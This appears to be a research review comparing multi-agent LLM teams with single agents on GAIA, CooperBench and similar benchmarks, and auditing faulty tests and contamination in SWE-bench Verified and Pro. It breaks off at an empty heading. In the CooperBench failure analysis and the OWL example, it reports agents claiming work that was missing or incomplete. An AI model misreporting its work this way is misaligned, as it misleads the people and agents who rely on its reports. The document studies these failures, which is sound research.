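With GPT-4.1, five of the six teams finished within three questions of the single agent. The sixth, Jarvis, beat it by 15 questions, or 9.1 points. The standard error of that gap is 5.4 points if the two scores are treated as separate samples. Two equally good systems would differ by at least 9.1 points about 9% of the time, so Jarvis's lead is not statistically significant by this test.

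A question-by-question comparison might be more sensitive. A 15-question lead would be significant at the 5% level if the two systems' results differed on at most 51 questions. Fu and colleagues do not report how many questions Jarvis and the single agent differed on. In a separate set of records, Jarvis and ChatEval differed on 51 of 163 questions, so the figure could easily fall on either side of the limit. The comparison also included six teams, any of which could have beaten the single agent by luck. A standard correction for six comparisons would lower the threshold from 5% to about 0.8%, and Jarvis would be unlikely to pass.

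The Qwen3-32B results give further reason for doubt, since all six teams solved fewer questions than the single agent, with Jarvis eight behind. With GPT-4.1, Jarvis led the single agent overall, but on GAIA's hardest level each solved five of the 26 questions.

Jarvis's lead may not be real, but Jarvis used 28% fewer tokens than the single agent. It used about 0.7 million tokens per correct answer, compared with 1.2 million for the single agent and 4.9 million for ChatEval. However, Jarvis's saved records list only one model call per question and leave out its tool calls, so readers cannot tell from them how dividing the work helped.

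A seventh team did much better, answering 110 questions correctly. Fu and colleagues had Claude Code create this team, which consisted of a planner, a solver, a verifier and a writer, all running on GPT-4.1. It ran in a different scaffold with different limits, and there was no single agent in that scaffold for comparison. In one case, the solver correctly reported how many non-native crocodiles a US government database listed in Florida, but the recorded steps include no search of the database. The verifier checked the answer's format and whether the reasoning looked consistent. The model may also have already known some of the public answers.

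### When the single agent is too weak, or the team too hard to reproduce

An unfair baseline can greatly exaggerate the benefit of using a team. *BusMA* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported 48.5% on GAIA for a team running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 17.6% for the same model alone. But the model alone could make only one round of tool calls, so the 31-point gap includes the benefit of making repeated rounds.

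Comparing a new result with a published score is also risky because the published score may not be reproducible. In *MiroFlow*, Su, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce two teams' scores on GAIA's validation set. OWL had reported 69.7%, but they obtained 53.9%. AgentOrchestra had reported 82.4%, but they obtained 54.6%, even after fixing bugs and retrying failed connections. A single agent that scored 65% would rank below both teams by the published scores but above both by the reproduced ones. Su and colleagues caution that their results do not prove the original claims wrong.

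### Two closer comparisons on GAIA

*JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), by a team at the Chinese retailer JD.com, compares a single agent with teams of two to four agents on GAIA's validation set. The systems ran mainly on Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini.

| System | Overall | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 71.5% | 84.9% | 75.6% | 30.8% |
| Planner and web-search agent | 69.9% | 80.6% | 74.4% | 33.5% |
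| The same two plus a reasoning and coding agent | 70.3% | 81.1% | 74.4% | 34.6% |
| All three plus a browser agent, first arrangement | 52.7% | 56.6% | 58.1% | 26.9% |
| All three plus a browser agent, second arrangement | 58.8% | 60.3% | 65.1% | 34.3% |
| Single agent and three-agent team, with a critic | 75.2% | 86.6% | 77.9% | 42.3% |

The three-agent team answered one more of the 26 Level 3 questions correctly than the single agent, but two fewer overall. The Level 3 numbers are too small to support the developers' conclusion that teams without a browser agent did significantly better on those questions.

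Adding a browser agent lowered the team's score by at least 11 points, though the drop could come from the browser tool as much as from the extra agent. The single agent lacked this tool and had a higher step limit than usual, so the comparison was not entirely equal.

The best system ran both the single agent and the three-agent team, then had a critic model compare their work and give the final answer. It got about six more answers right than the single agent, but it required paying for both systems and the critic. JD.com's developers did not test whether running the single agent twice with a critic would have worked as well.

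Su and colleagues ran a more even comparison using GPT-5. In the multi-agent team, a main agent delegated subtasks to specialised agents, while the single agent did all the subtasks itself in one longer context. They tested both on GAIA and on 200-task samples from BrowseComp, which asks for facts that take persistent searching to find, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions.

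| | GAIA | BrowseComp | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 74.8% | 63.9% | 40.6% |
| Team | 71.9% | 68.3% | 42.0% |

The team did better on the broader searches and worse on GAIA. Su and colleagues attribute this to GAIA's long sequences of dependent steps, in which an early error can make all the later steps wrong. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak because even the largest gap, 4.4 points on BrowseComp, is no more than about one standard error if the two scores are treated as separate samples.

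Extra computation could make up the team's deficit on GAIA. Running four GPT-5 agents in parallel and combining their answers raised the team's score from 71.9% to 74.6%, almost the same as the single agent's score without parallel runs. Having a model rewrite the final answer in the required format raised the score from 59.6% to 73.9%, a far larger effect than that of running agents in parallel or of using a team instead of a single agent. If only one system in a comparison had this formatting step, the resulting difference could easily be mistaken for an effect of teamwork.

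### Errors that pass between agents

Su and colleagues traced one of the team's wrong answers to a low-resolution picture. One agent misread it and passed its conclusion to the next agent, which accepted the conclusion because it had not seen the details. The single agent made the same kind of mistake but still had the earlier evidence in its context and corrected itself later.

*Beyond Rule-Based Workflows* (Ren, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in OWL. A web agent had to find the winners of the US television show *Survivor* and their birth dates. It found all the winners but only some of the dates, and still marked the subtask as successful. The other agents then worked from the incomplete list and got the wrong answer. OWL had no suitable rule for a partly completed subtask.

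Teams can also make errors when only one agent has access to a tool. In a chemistry question that Peng and colleagues examined, a web agent wrongly reported that a molecule had the required symmetry. The coordinating agent had no search tool to check this, so it submitted the answer the web agent had presented with more confidence.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures into 14 types in three broad groups: poor design of the system and its roles, agents that misunderstand or ignore one another, and inadequate checking of the result. People could apply these types consistently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, according to Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The missing birth dates are an example of inadequate checking, while the misread picture shows how a message can leave out what the next agent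 needs. A developer could use the categories to find weak points in a team, but they do not show whether a single agent would have failed less often.

Better coordination can limit how much performance a team loses, especially if some of its agents are unreliable. Ren and colleagues compared OWL with their own design, in which an orchestrator follows the whole task and can question any agent. When every agent ran on the strong model Grok 4.1 Fast, both teams scored 64.2% on GAIA. When the worker agents ran on the weaker GPT-4.1 Mini, OWL fell to 55.2%, but the new design scored 63.6%. The study had no single-agent run, so it shows only that the new design tolerated weak workers better than OWL did.

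### Which tasks suit a team

Kim and colleagues, at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the broadest of these comparisons. They tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and designs on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tools, prompts and computing budgets were the same for each design:

- a single agent
- independent agents whose answers the system combines at the end
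- a centralised team with an orchestrator
- a decentralised team whose members exchange messages directly
- a hybrid with an orchestrator and direct messages

Results depended on how the task divided up. On financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts, a centralised team scored 80.8% higher than the single agent. The percentages here are relative, so this gain would raise a score of 30% to about 54%. On web browsing, a decentralised team scored 9.2% higher than the single agent. On a game-planning test, every team scored lower than the single agent, by 39% to 70%. Each step in a plan limits what can come next, so agents that plan separately can easily produce steps that do not fit together.

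Dividing a fixed budget also leaves less for each agent. In tasks with many tools, agents may use up their share on messages and instructions before doing much work. Kim and colleagues found that teams had more trouble with such tasks. They also found that errors multiplied 17.2 times in teams of independent agents, compared with 4.4 times in centralised teams, where an orchestrator could catch mistakes before combining the results.

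A fixed total budget is a strict test, and it removes an advantage that Anthropic describes, which is that a research team can do well partly because its members together read more than would fit in one context. Kim and colleagues' result is therefore most useful to a developer deciding how to spend a given amount of money. If a wrong answer would have serious consequences, a developer might accept a team that uses four times as many tokens for a small improvement. Fu and colleagues' test is less strict because it set no total budget.

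Kim and colleagues also estimated that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent scores above about 45%. One possible reason, shown by the ChatEval calculation, is that more accurate first answers leave fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to break. But 45% is not a firm boundary, since in tests by Su and colleagues the team outperformed a single agent that scored 63.9% on BrowseComp. The statistical model behind the estimate explains only 37% of the variation in performance. It was more reliable for choosing between designs, and correctly predicted the best one for 87% of the combinations set aside to test it.

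Checking the licences of 40 libraries is a good task for a team of agents because the search is broad, each library can be checked independently, and an error about one does not affect the rest. Tracing a crash through several functions suits a single agent better because each finding determines where to look next.

### What this implies for SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified is one of the six benchmarks Kim and colleagues used. Most of its tasks resemble the crash more than the licence search, because an agent has to find the fault before it can fix it, and the fix is usually small.

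Fu and colleagues' tests include two sets of short programming exercises, MBPP and HumanEval. All six teams beat the single agent on MBPP, scoring 72% to 76% compared with 68.5%. Four beat it on HumanEval, where LLM-Debate led by nearly 10 points. Each exercise requires only one short function, so agents can compare complete solutions without searching a large project or keeping edits consistent across files. The gains may not carry over to repairs in real projects.

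SWE-bench Verified also leaves teams little room to improve on a single agent, because Claude Opus 5 working alone fails only about 15 of the tasks. To learn whether teams help with software engineering, researchers would need tasks that a strong single agent often fails.

### Older models and newer advice

Most of these comparisons used models from 2025, and switching to a newer model can raise scores more than using a team. Fu and colleagues' single agent answered 62 of GAIA's 165 questions correctly with GPT-4.1 and 108 with GLM-5. This gain of 28 percentage points is three times Jarvis's lead.

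Better models could strengthen or weaken the case for teams. A stronger single agent makes fewer mistakes for a team to correct and can keep track of more information by itself. But stronger models may also write clearer messages and notice more of one another's errors. The comparisons with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 cannot show which effect is larger, so they are weak evidence about how teams of the best models would do in late 2026.

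Cognition revised its advice in April 2026, ten months after Yan's original post. Yan wrote that a narrower class of teams now works, and Cognition has built some of them into Devin. In these teams, several agents can contribute ideas, but "writes stay single-threaded", meaning that only one agent at a time changes the code. This avoids the clash between the bird and the background, because a single agent makes both. The revised advice leaves open whether several agents can safely write code at once, which the benchmark CooperBench tests.

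## Tests in which agents must coordinate, 2025–2026

Gaia2 (2025) includes tasks that an agent can complete only with the help of other agents, and CooperBench (2026) has two agents change the same code at the same time. The earlier benchmarks WebVoyager, GAIA and SWE-bench give each task to one system, which never has to work around anyone else's changes.

### Gaia2

In Gaia2, events continue while the agent works, so a slow agent can miss a deadline or act on old information. Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* reports separate scores for seven abilities, including search, keeping to time limits and working with other agents. Meta submitted these results in September 2025:

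| Model | Search | Time limits | Working with other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 79.6% | 0.0% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 64.2% | 2.3% | 24.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, extended thinking | 60.6% | 8.5% | 32.5% |

GPT-5 was the best of the 16 entries at search, but Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at working with other agents. A search score could therefore mislead a developer choosing a model for a team of agents. More reasoning also raised GPT-5's search score but lowered its other two, probably because the model took longer to act. These models are more than a year old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

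### How CooperBench works

In January 2026, researchers at Stanford University and the software company SAP released *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a more direct test of teamwork. They started with 34 pull requests from 12 open-source libraries, none of which appear in SWE-bench. For each pull request, they wrote further features that the project might want in the same part of the code, along with tests and reference solutions.

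Any two features from the same group make a task, so a group of six features gives 15 tasks. The full benchmark has 199 features and 652 tasks. The researchers also wrote a combined solution for each group that passes all its tests, which shows that the features can work together. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, but in 77.3% of tasks the two reference solutions produce a merge conflict, meaning they edit the same code in incompatible ways.

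Each agent sees only its own feature and works in its own copy of the project. It cannot open its partner's copy, but it can send messages, which appear in the partner's context at the next step. The instructions warn both agents that the grader will merge their changes, and tell them to agree on who edits which lines. There is no orchestrator. Grading has three steps:

1. When both agents have stopped, the grader merges their changes with Git, the program that most projects use to track and combine versions of their code.
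2. If that does not produce working code, the grader tries keeping both agents' lines wherever they clash. It then tries a small language model trained to repair trivial clashes, such as different indentation. If the changes still conflict, both agents fail.
3. The grader runs the tests for both features on the merged code. The pair passes only if both sets of tests pass.

### One pair of features

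One task involves Jinja, a Python library that fills web-page templates with data. Jinja has a function that groups items, which a template might use to list a site's users by city. One agent had to add an option called `case_sensitive`, off by default, which controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as different values. The other had to add an option called `reverse`, which puts the groups in descending order.

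Both options belong in the function's parameter list, so separate edits there would conflict. A correct merge would include `case_sensitive=False, reverse=False`.

The agents exchanged 10 messages totalling more than 3,000 words. They agreed that the function was in lines 1161–1230 of a particular file, and the first agent told the second where to insert its option. To avoid a conflict, the second agent added both options itself and reported that `case_sensitive` was `True` by default. With that default, "CA" and "ca" would form separate groups, contrary to the first feature's description. Neither agent noticed the mistake, and the pair failed.

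Khatua and colleagues argue that one message stating the correct default would have prevented this failure. But the first agent had mentioned that default, so the second agent also needed to use that information.

### Two agents did worse than one

For comparison, the researchers gave both features to a single agent:

| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by two agents | Relative drop |
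|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 38% |
| Qwen3 | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve about 25% of tasks when working in pairs, roughly half of what one agent achieves. Their abstract also reports an average drop of 30% across models. The counts in their table show a larger drop, with pairs solving about 46% fewer tasks than single agents across all five models.

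The version that Khatua and colleagues presented at a conference in October 2026 gives the average drop as "at least 30%". In an added check, the best models still failed about half of the tasks in which each agent could implement its own feature when working alone, so the difficulty of the features cannot explain these failures.

In an experiment on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this decline would occur even with perfect coordination if each new agent brought another feature that had to work. If features succeed independently, the two-agent rate implies about 57% for three features and 47% for four. The observed rates are lower, but the sample is too small to measure the extra loss precisely.

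### Why messages did not raise the score

Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts. Pairs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn had conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. But final scores were almost the same in a version of the test without messages.

The grading method explains part of this. When the grader used only an ordinary Git merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without. After the grader's automatic repairs, both figures rose to 27.9%. The messages mostly prevented clashes that the grader could repair anyway, so they would have been more useful in a project without automatic repairs.

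Another reason, which Khatua and colleagues emphasise, is that the agents discussed where to edit more successfully than what the code should do. The Jinja task illustrates this. Two changes can be on different lines and still rely on different defaults, or one can call a function that the other has renamed. Git merges such changes without reporting a conflict.

The researchers also read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination broke down, and sorted the causes into three groups:

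- **Wrong expectations (42%).** An agent had received its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In one run, an agent said exactly where it would insert a list of filters, and its partner wrote code that ignored the list.
- **Broken commitments (32%).** An agent said it would do something, or had done it, but the work was missing. One reported that it had added a check at lines 100–104, but the merged code did not contain it.
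- **Poor communication (26%).** Agents left questions unanswered or sent vague information. One asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never received a reply.

In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), the study's senior researcher, Diyi Yang, concludes that "social intelligence – not coding skill – is the key bottleneck". The study supports her view that coding skill is not enough, but the agents' inability to see each other's code also contributed to some of these failures. An agent that could open its partner's copy might have noticed the missing check at lines 100–104 before submitting its own work.

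### Adding shared code and a lead agent

In a May 2026 test with GPT-5.5, CooperBench compared a single agent with two peers who shared code through Git, and with a team in which one agent was the lead. The lead wrote one feature, then combined it with the other agent's work and tested the result. The team also shared a task list and a file for notes.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Pass rate | Median time |
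|---|---|---|---|
| Two peers sharing code | 329 of 645 | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| One agent | 362 of 652 | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Team with a lead | 390 of 636 | 61% | 4 min 23 s |
| Team with a lead, without formal request commands | 403 of 651 | 62% | 4 min 6 s |

The simpler team scored about six points higher than the single agent, a difference of a little more than two standard errors. The difference is probably real, but the logs contain no token counts, so a single agent with the same computing budget might have done equally well. The team also had no advantage in speed. After the second agent finished, the lead agent typically spent another two minutes combining the changes.

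On a subset of 50 tasks, the full team solved 31 (62%). It solved 20 of 48 (42%) without the task list and 15 of 46 (33%) without the shared notes. These large drops suggest that a written record helps more than messages alone. On the same subset, CooperBench (2026) also tested peers who could only exchange messages. They solved 27% of the tasks, while a single agent solved 51%, similar to the January results with older models.

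The size of the team's advantage depended on the scaffold. In mini-SWE-agent, a simpler scaffold, the team scored 58% and the single agent 56%, and another run of the same team scored only 50%. The comparison with peers is also flawed because, when the peers' changes conflicted, the May grader used only the first agent's changes, which did not include the second feature. The January grader had tried to repair such conflicts, so the peers' scores in the two studies are not directly comparable.

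### Taking turns and enforcing rules

Agents can avoid most merge conflicts by working in turn. In June, CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) tested a design in which the second agent starts from the first agent's finished code. Over 28 tasks, this design never broke a feature that a single agent had implemented correctly. Agents working in parallel broke such features in seven tasks.

Agents taking turns did no better than a single agent, however. On 14 tasks with closely connected features, the turn-taking team and the single agent each solved five, and the parallel design solved two. The second agent on the turn-taking team often broke the first agent's feature while adding its own. The developers then required the first agent to leave a short test that the second agent had to keep passing, and the team solved eight. Three extra successes are too few to show that the rule helped, and it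 produced no gain on another 14 tasks. The results do fit Cognition's advice to let only one agent at a time change the code.

*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns lessons from earlier conflicts into rules that software enforces. For example, a team might adopt a rule that another agent must review any change to a shared function before the merge. Relic solved 371 of 469 CooperBench tasks (79.1%), which its developers describe as the best reported result for a team of peers.

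That 79.1% excludes 183 tasks that Du and colleagues classed as broken, more than a quarter of the benchmark, so it is not directly comparable with scores on all 652. A fairer comparison used the same model for every system on 47 tasks. A single agent solved 26 and Relic solved 28, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The benchmark developers' pair of peer agents did worse than the single agent on these tasks, so Relic seems at least to have avoided that drop in performance.

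### Conflicts in public repositories

CooperBench's designers chose its features because they might clash, whereas *AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) measures how often agents' changes clash in public projects. The study repeated the merges of 107,026 pull requests written by coding agents and found conflicts in 27.67% of them. Larger changes conflicted more often, at a rate of about 10% for pull requests that changed around 2 lines and nearly 30% for those that changed around 25.

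The 27.67% conflict rate covers only agents' pull requests that were still open or that projects had closed without merging, about 15% of the collection Ogenrwot and Businge started with. If none of the merged requests had conflicted, the rate for the whole collection would be about 4%. The real rate is probably higher, since developers must have resolved some conflicts before merging. The study tested each request against the project's main code, so many of the conflicts may have been with changes made by people rather than by other agents.

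*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, July 2026) looked for clashes between agents in 33,596 agent-written pull requests across 2,807 projects. Of these requests, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's request in the same project. In nearly all overlapping pairs, both requests came from the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex.

The researchers then tried to merge one overlapping pair from each of several hundred projects. Pairs from different products conflicted 41.7% of the time, compared with 19.8% for pairs from the same product. Most conflicts were in source code. In about a quarter of the conflict reports, one agent had changed a file that the other had deleted.

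The difference between products may not be real. In October, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) compared the two kinds of pair within the same 60 projects and found rates of 28.3% and 43.3%. The gap was not statistically significant, and the researchers no longer claim that mixing products causes more conflicts.

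Their follow-up also shows that giving each agent different files does not prevent every conflict. In 47.3% of the conflicting pairs, the two agents had not edited any of the same files. They conflicted probably because they had started from different versions of the project, so one agent's copy included other people's recent changes to a file that the other agent was editing. A developer can detect these conflicts with a trial merge, which typically took 0.02 seconds. But a trial merge cannot detect a wrong default like the one in Jinja, so these studies underestimate how often agents' changes are incompatible.

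### Shared task records

Agents can also waste effort without causing a conflict, for example when two of them fix the same bug and one fix is thrown away. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, studied this problem with a tool he built called grite, which stores a shared record of tasks alongside the code. He simulated 32 agents choosing tasks from a common list:

| What the agents could use | Completed work that repeated a finished task | Different tasks finished per round |
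|---|---|---|
| Nothing shared | 78% | 2.33 |
| Locks that reserve a task | 64% | 3.84 |
| Locks and a record of finished tasks | 0% | 8.00 |

Locks alone were not enough because they only stopped two agents from doing a task at the same time. Once the first agent finished and released the lock, another could start the same task.

Sarkar's agents were simple programs working on abstract tasks, with no language model and no real code. They always checked the record and skipped finished tasks, so the fall to 0% follows almost directly from the design. A language model might forget to check the record, or miss that two differently worded bug reports describe the same fault. The simulation is good evidence that a team needs a record of finished work as well as locks, but it cannot show how much duplication a real team would avoid.

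### Which teams CooperBench represents

The original CooperBench test best represents agents that work side by side without a manager, such as when two developers each start an agent on the same project. The July study shows that agents' work often overlaps, but few of those agents work on features as closely connected as CooperBench's. Subramanian and colleagues found that only 7.4% of 577,045 overlapping pairs edited any of the same files.

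The original CooperBench test is a poor guide to how teams with an orchestrator, such as Magentic-One, will perform, because an orchestrator can give closely connected features to the same agent or change the plan when a problem appears. The test's pairs of agents also had no opportunity to fix a failed merge. In most software projects, a developer whose change conflicts with someone else's can see the conflict, correct the code and rerun the tests. The lead agent in the May tests did much the same, which may explain why its team outperformed the peers.

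The lack of a manager does not fully explain the agents' poor results. The conference version of *CooperBench* reports that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. People can evidently coordinate well enough without a manager or a view of each other's code, at least on small features like these.

Putting a person in charge of agents may not solve their coordination problems. *TeamBench* (2026), which tests teams whose members have separate roles, includes a study of 40 sessions with human participants. All-human teams put more effort into sharing missing information, while people paired with agents often approved the work quickly.

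## Faulty tests and leaked answers in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, 2026

SWE-bench and CooperBench count a code change as correct when it passes a fixed set of tests. In 2026, several groups checked the tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark intended as its successor. They found many tests that reject working code and others that accept broken code. They also found that solutions to some tasks had leaked to some models in advance.

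### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

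OpenAI reported on 23 February 2026 that 82 of the 138 tasks it audited (59.4%) had serious faults. About 49 had tests that were too narrow, 26 had tests that were too wide, and 7 had other faults. The 82 tasks make up 16% of the full 500, which is a minimum for the benchmark because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The 59.4% is probably far too high for the benchmark as a whole, because the audited tasks were ones a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are one reason that might happen.

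A narrow test accepts only one way of writing a correct fix. In the task pylint-4551, a user of the code-checking tool Pylint wanted its class diagrams to show the types that programmers declare in their code. The developer's fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name even though the issue never mentions it. An agent that draws the right diagram with a differently named function fails before the tests check any diagram. Jimenez and colleagues tried to filter out tasks of this kind when they built SWE-bench, but missed this one.

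A wide test checks for behaviour that the issue does not describe. In sympy-18199, a user reported that a SymPy function for solving equations with remainders missed zero as a solution. The developer's pull request fixed that fault and two others in the same function, and its tests cover all three. The task description mentions only the missing zero, so an agent that fixes only that fault will fail the tests.

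Adding a tester agent would not solve either problem, because nothing in the issue would tell it what the hidden tests require.

OpenAI called the flawed tasks extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable person or model. Claude Opus 5 later failed only about 15 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so it passed at least about 67 of the 82 flawed ones. The engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly, and a model can sometimes guess a missing name from a project's conventions. Claude Opus 5 may also have seen the answers.

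### Solutions that models already knew

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not mention. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified:

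1. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, reference fix and tests.
2. It questioned the other model for up to 15 turns, changing its approach according to the replies.
3. A judge model rated how much specific information about the task each reply contained.
4. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given away too much in its questions.
5. OpenAI staff reviewed the examples that they published.

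All three models reproduced details that they could hardly have guessed:

| Model | Information in the question | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | Identifier and part of the description of a Django task | The class, the method and the exact condition that the fix added |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Identifier and subject of an Astropy task | The file, the method, the four lines that the fix changed and the comment above them, word for word |
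| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | Identifier of a Django task | Details of the description, the new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change |

These examples are strong evidence that each model had seen at least some solutions in training. They do not show how much contamination raised the scores, because OpenAI published examples rather than a count of affected tasks. A model that recalls a fix under persistent questioning may not recall it while working on the bug, although the `edit_only` case shows that a model can.

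Some of this knowledge would be useful at work, since an experienced Django developer also remembers what changed in version 4.1, but it would not help with private code.

Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's creators, rejects the claim that public source material makes the benchmark invalid. He points out that scores were near zero at first, which would be surprising if models had simply memorised the answers. In 2023, Claude 2 solved only 1.96% of the original tasks, though the fixes were already public. The low early scores are a good argument that exposure to public code does not by itself produce a high score, but they are a weaker defence of recent scores, because newer models can reproduce some of the fixes.

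### How many tasks are unfair

Two other checks of SWE-bench Verified gave more favourable results than OpenAI's. Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks are faulty, and METR found one wrongly rejected issue out of 27 in its maintainer study. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark still repeats the 5% to 10% figure, though it now also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Most of the difference between Brand and Denain's estimate and OpenAI's comes from how often reviewers judged a task to be faulty. Brand and Denain rejected 35% of the unsolved tasks they examined. At that rate, about 48 of OpenAI's 138 tasks would be faulty, or just under 10% of the benchmark, but OpenAI's engineers found 82. They may have used a looser definition of a fault, but with six or more people reviewing each task, they were also more likely than a smaller team to notice a hidden requirement. Brand and Denain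 meant their criteria to be strict enough to give an upper bound, so the definition alone may not explain the gap.

OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that would reject some correct fix, while METR's maintainers judged whether particular patches that tests had rejected deserved to be merged. A patch can fail an unfair test and still be wrong for another reason. The maintainers also turned down about a third of the human-written reference fixes, so they would probably have turned down some working patches by agents. METR's sample covered only three projects, none of them Pylint or SymPy. Even if the sample had been random, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

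Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used two judge models to check all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*. Each model read a task's description and tests, then judged whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models judged that some correct fix would fail. This method caught 89% of the tasks whose tests human auditors had found too strict, and wrongly flagged 4% of the tasks known to be fine.

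The judges flagged 117 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 23%. In one, a user reported that a Django date selector crashed when someone entered an enormous year. The issue does not specify what the selector should return instead, but the test accepts only the text "0-0-0".

| Source | What reviewers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, 2025 | 40 of the 85 tasks that five leading systems had all failed | 14 faulty; estimated 5–10% of the benchmark |
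| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently | 82 faulty; at least 16% of the benchmark |
| METR, March 2026 | 31 rejected patches for 27 issues | Valid patches rejected on 1 issue |
| Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026 | All 500 tasks, using two judge models | 117 flagged as too strict, or 23% |

Aggarwal and Hu also checked whether the flagged tests had rejected good work. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen only the test requirements that the task descriptions left open, then regraded 2,186 failed patches from the 30 best submissions. Each patch had failed only the tests for the new behaviour and had broken nothing else. With the loosened tests, 61% passed.

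Some of those patches may still be wrong, because loosening any test lets more patches pass. When the researchers had the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of correct patches that the original tests rejected. Counting all of those patches as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the 30 submissions and change the rank of 28 of them. Aime's lead over OpenHands on this benchmark is only three tasks.

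### Tests that accept wrong patches

Weak tests distort scores in the opposite direction, because wrong patches pass when no test covers their errors. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) first added tests for code that the original tests had left unchecked. They then generated plausible but wrong patches and wrote further tests to reject them. This strengthened the tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

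About one in five of the 30 best agents' patches that had been counted as correct failed the stronger tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. But some of the rejected patches may be correct, since an added test can be too narrow in the same way as the test for `get_annotation`, so the fall is best read as a rough estimate of the size of the problem.

The errors from strict and weak tests may partly cancel out in a total score, but the total is then less informative than it looks. If a system lost credit for 40 correct fixes and gained it for 40 wrong ones, its pass rate would be accurate, but 40 of its passing patches would not work.

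### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Researchers at the data company Scale AI designed this benchmark to contain larger tasks and reduce contamination (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*). Its average reference fix changes 107 lines across 4.1 files. The public tasks use Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript.

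The benchmark's 1,865 tasks form three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Projects | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone can download the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 open-source projects | Scale AI keeps the tasks private to check for overfitting to the public set |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 codebases from start-ups | Scale AI publishes scores but not the code |

The open-source projects' licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. Companies could still do so, however, which makes the private sets the stronger safeguard.

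Deng and colleagues also tried to prevent narrow tests from rejecting correct solutions. Each task includes a problem statement, a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of the functions and classes that the tests use. In this format, the Pylint task would have included the name `get_annotation`. The extra detail makes grading fairer, but it also gives the agent a much clearer request than many developers get.

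GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones. Contamination could explain part of that gap, but the commercial codebases may also be harder, and the test conditions may have differed. Scale AI limited agents to 50 turns and $2 per task in its first runs. In October 2025 it acknowledged that these limits had lowered scores, and started new runs with up to 250 turns and no cost limit.

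The best public score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting figure probably came from the restricted runs, so not all of the 57-point rise reflects better models. The scaffold also affects scores. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 mini scored 38.3% with a basic command-line scaffold and 50.7% with OpenAI's Codex.

### OpenAI withdraws its recommendation

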